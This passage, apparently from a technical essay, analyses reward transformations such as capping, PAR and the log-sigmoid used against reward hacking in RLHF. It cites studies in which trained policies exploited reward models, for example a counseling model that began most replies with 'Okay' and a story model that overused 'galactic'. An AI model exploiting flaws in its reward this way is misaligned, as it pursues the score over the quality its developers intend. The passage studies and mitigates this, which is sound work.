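| Sigmoid of the average | 0.99995 | 0.881 |
| Average of the sigmoids | 0.505 | 0.881 |

If we cap the average reward, the hacking policy can get nearly the maximum by hacking in 1% of its responses, without improving the other 99%. If the reference model writes the hack once in a million samples, this policy's KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats. Kwa and colleagues argue that with a heavy-tailed reward, every near-optimal policy for a capped average leaves the true reward about where it started. Capping each response's reward prevents this, because hacks in 1% of responses can then contribute at most 1% of the maximum average. PAR and the log-sigmoid both transform individual rewards.

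### The cost of saturation

A saturated reward barely separates an excellent answer from a good one. Under PAR, answers that score 5 and 10 points above the reference get rewards that differ by only 0.007, and a fixed ceiling of 5 makes the rewards equal. This does harm only if the reward model can tell which answer is better.

Wang, Lin and colleagues found both effects in a method that uses the reward to choose each next token without changing the language model's weights. When they relied heavily on an uncapped reward, GPT-4 rated less than 40% of the answers as at least as good as the base model's. Capping the reward at 5 or 2 raised that share, and the cap of 2 prevented reward hacking altogether. In another test, a hard cap reduced the average score from 3.10 to 2.96 with one decoding method, while a sigmoid raised it to 3.37. The reward model that guided the decoding also produced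 these scores, so they are better evidence of lost distinctions than of true quality.

They also prove that if the true rewards are known and the shaped reward must lie between 0 and B, the average true reward is highest when every response above a certain threshold gets B and every response below it gets 0. This result takes B and β as fixed. Under a fixed KL budget, the true reward would be optimal, and flattening it would only discard information.

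The reference score determines where saturation starts. A higher reference preserves more distinctions among good answers but leaves the policy more exposed to errors in high scores. If the reference is far above everything the policy writes, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line and gives no protection. For PAR, Fu and colleagues found that predicted preference probabilities matched DeepSeek-V3's judgments only up to about 0.8. PAR's slope at that point is still 64% of its maximum, so training still pushes the policy toward unreliable scores.

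PAR also levels off at the bottom, so it penalizes a terrible response little more than a bad one. Suppose a policy's responses score 2 points above the reference 90% of the time and 10 points below it the rest of the time. Its average PAR reward is 0.79, well above the 0.5 for matching the reference, but its average log-sigmoid reward is −1.11, worse than the −0.69 for matching.

Kwa and colleagues raise a similar concern about tasks where extreme outcomes matter, such as stock trading. If developers clip profits and losses to between −1 and 1, a trade that makes 1 nine times out of ten and loses 100 the tenth time has an average reward of 0.8, although it loses 9.1 on average.

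### Errors that no cap can correct

All the transformations in the table keep responses in the same order, except where clipping or a ceiling creates ties. Best-of-n therefore selects the same response under PAR or the log-sigmoid as under the raw reward. Reinforcement learning with a weak enough KL penalty also favors that response. In the earlier three-response example, the reward model scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 5, but only B is truly better. With A as the reference response, PAR turns the scores into 0.5, 0.73 and 0.99.

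| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, β = 1.7 | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| PAR, β = 0.12 | 21% | 60% | 19% |
| PAR, β = 0.05 | 0.3% | 13% | 86% |

The first two rows use roughly the best β for each reward. PAR shrinks C's lead over B much more than B's lead over A, which raises the share of the good response from 37% to 60%. But C still has the highest reward, so it gets most of the share once β is small enough. The bounded proxies that Zhang and colleagues studied had the same limit, since misranking the best responses was enough to cause overoptimization.

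Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues show what such ranking errors look like in practice in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). They trained a counseling model against a Bradley–Terry reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and the score on an outside benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 while the reward kept rising. A story-writing policy trained on a different reward model came to use the word "galactic" in almost every story. Neither run used a critic, so an unstable critic can't explain these failures.

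They then added about 15,000 preference pairs that targeted the counseling flaws and retrained the reward model. The new policy exploited it too, mostly through different flaws.

They did not test caps. But if a reply scores higher with "Okay" than without it, it still scores higher after any increasing transformation of the reward. A cap can make the advantage too small to matter much, but the reward still does not favor dropping the word.

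The paper's own method can reverse the order. During training, a language model searches high-scoring responses for suspicious patterns, and a second model checks each new response for them. Each pattern found lowers the response's score by 0.5 points, which is enough to put the reply without "Okay" ahead if the two scores were close. With these penalties, the counseling model scored 3.80 on the outside benchmark at the end of training, higher than the best checkpoint trained on the reward model alone.
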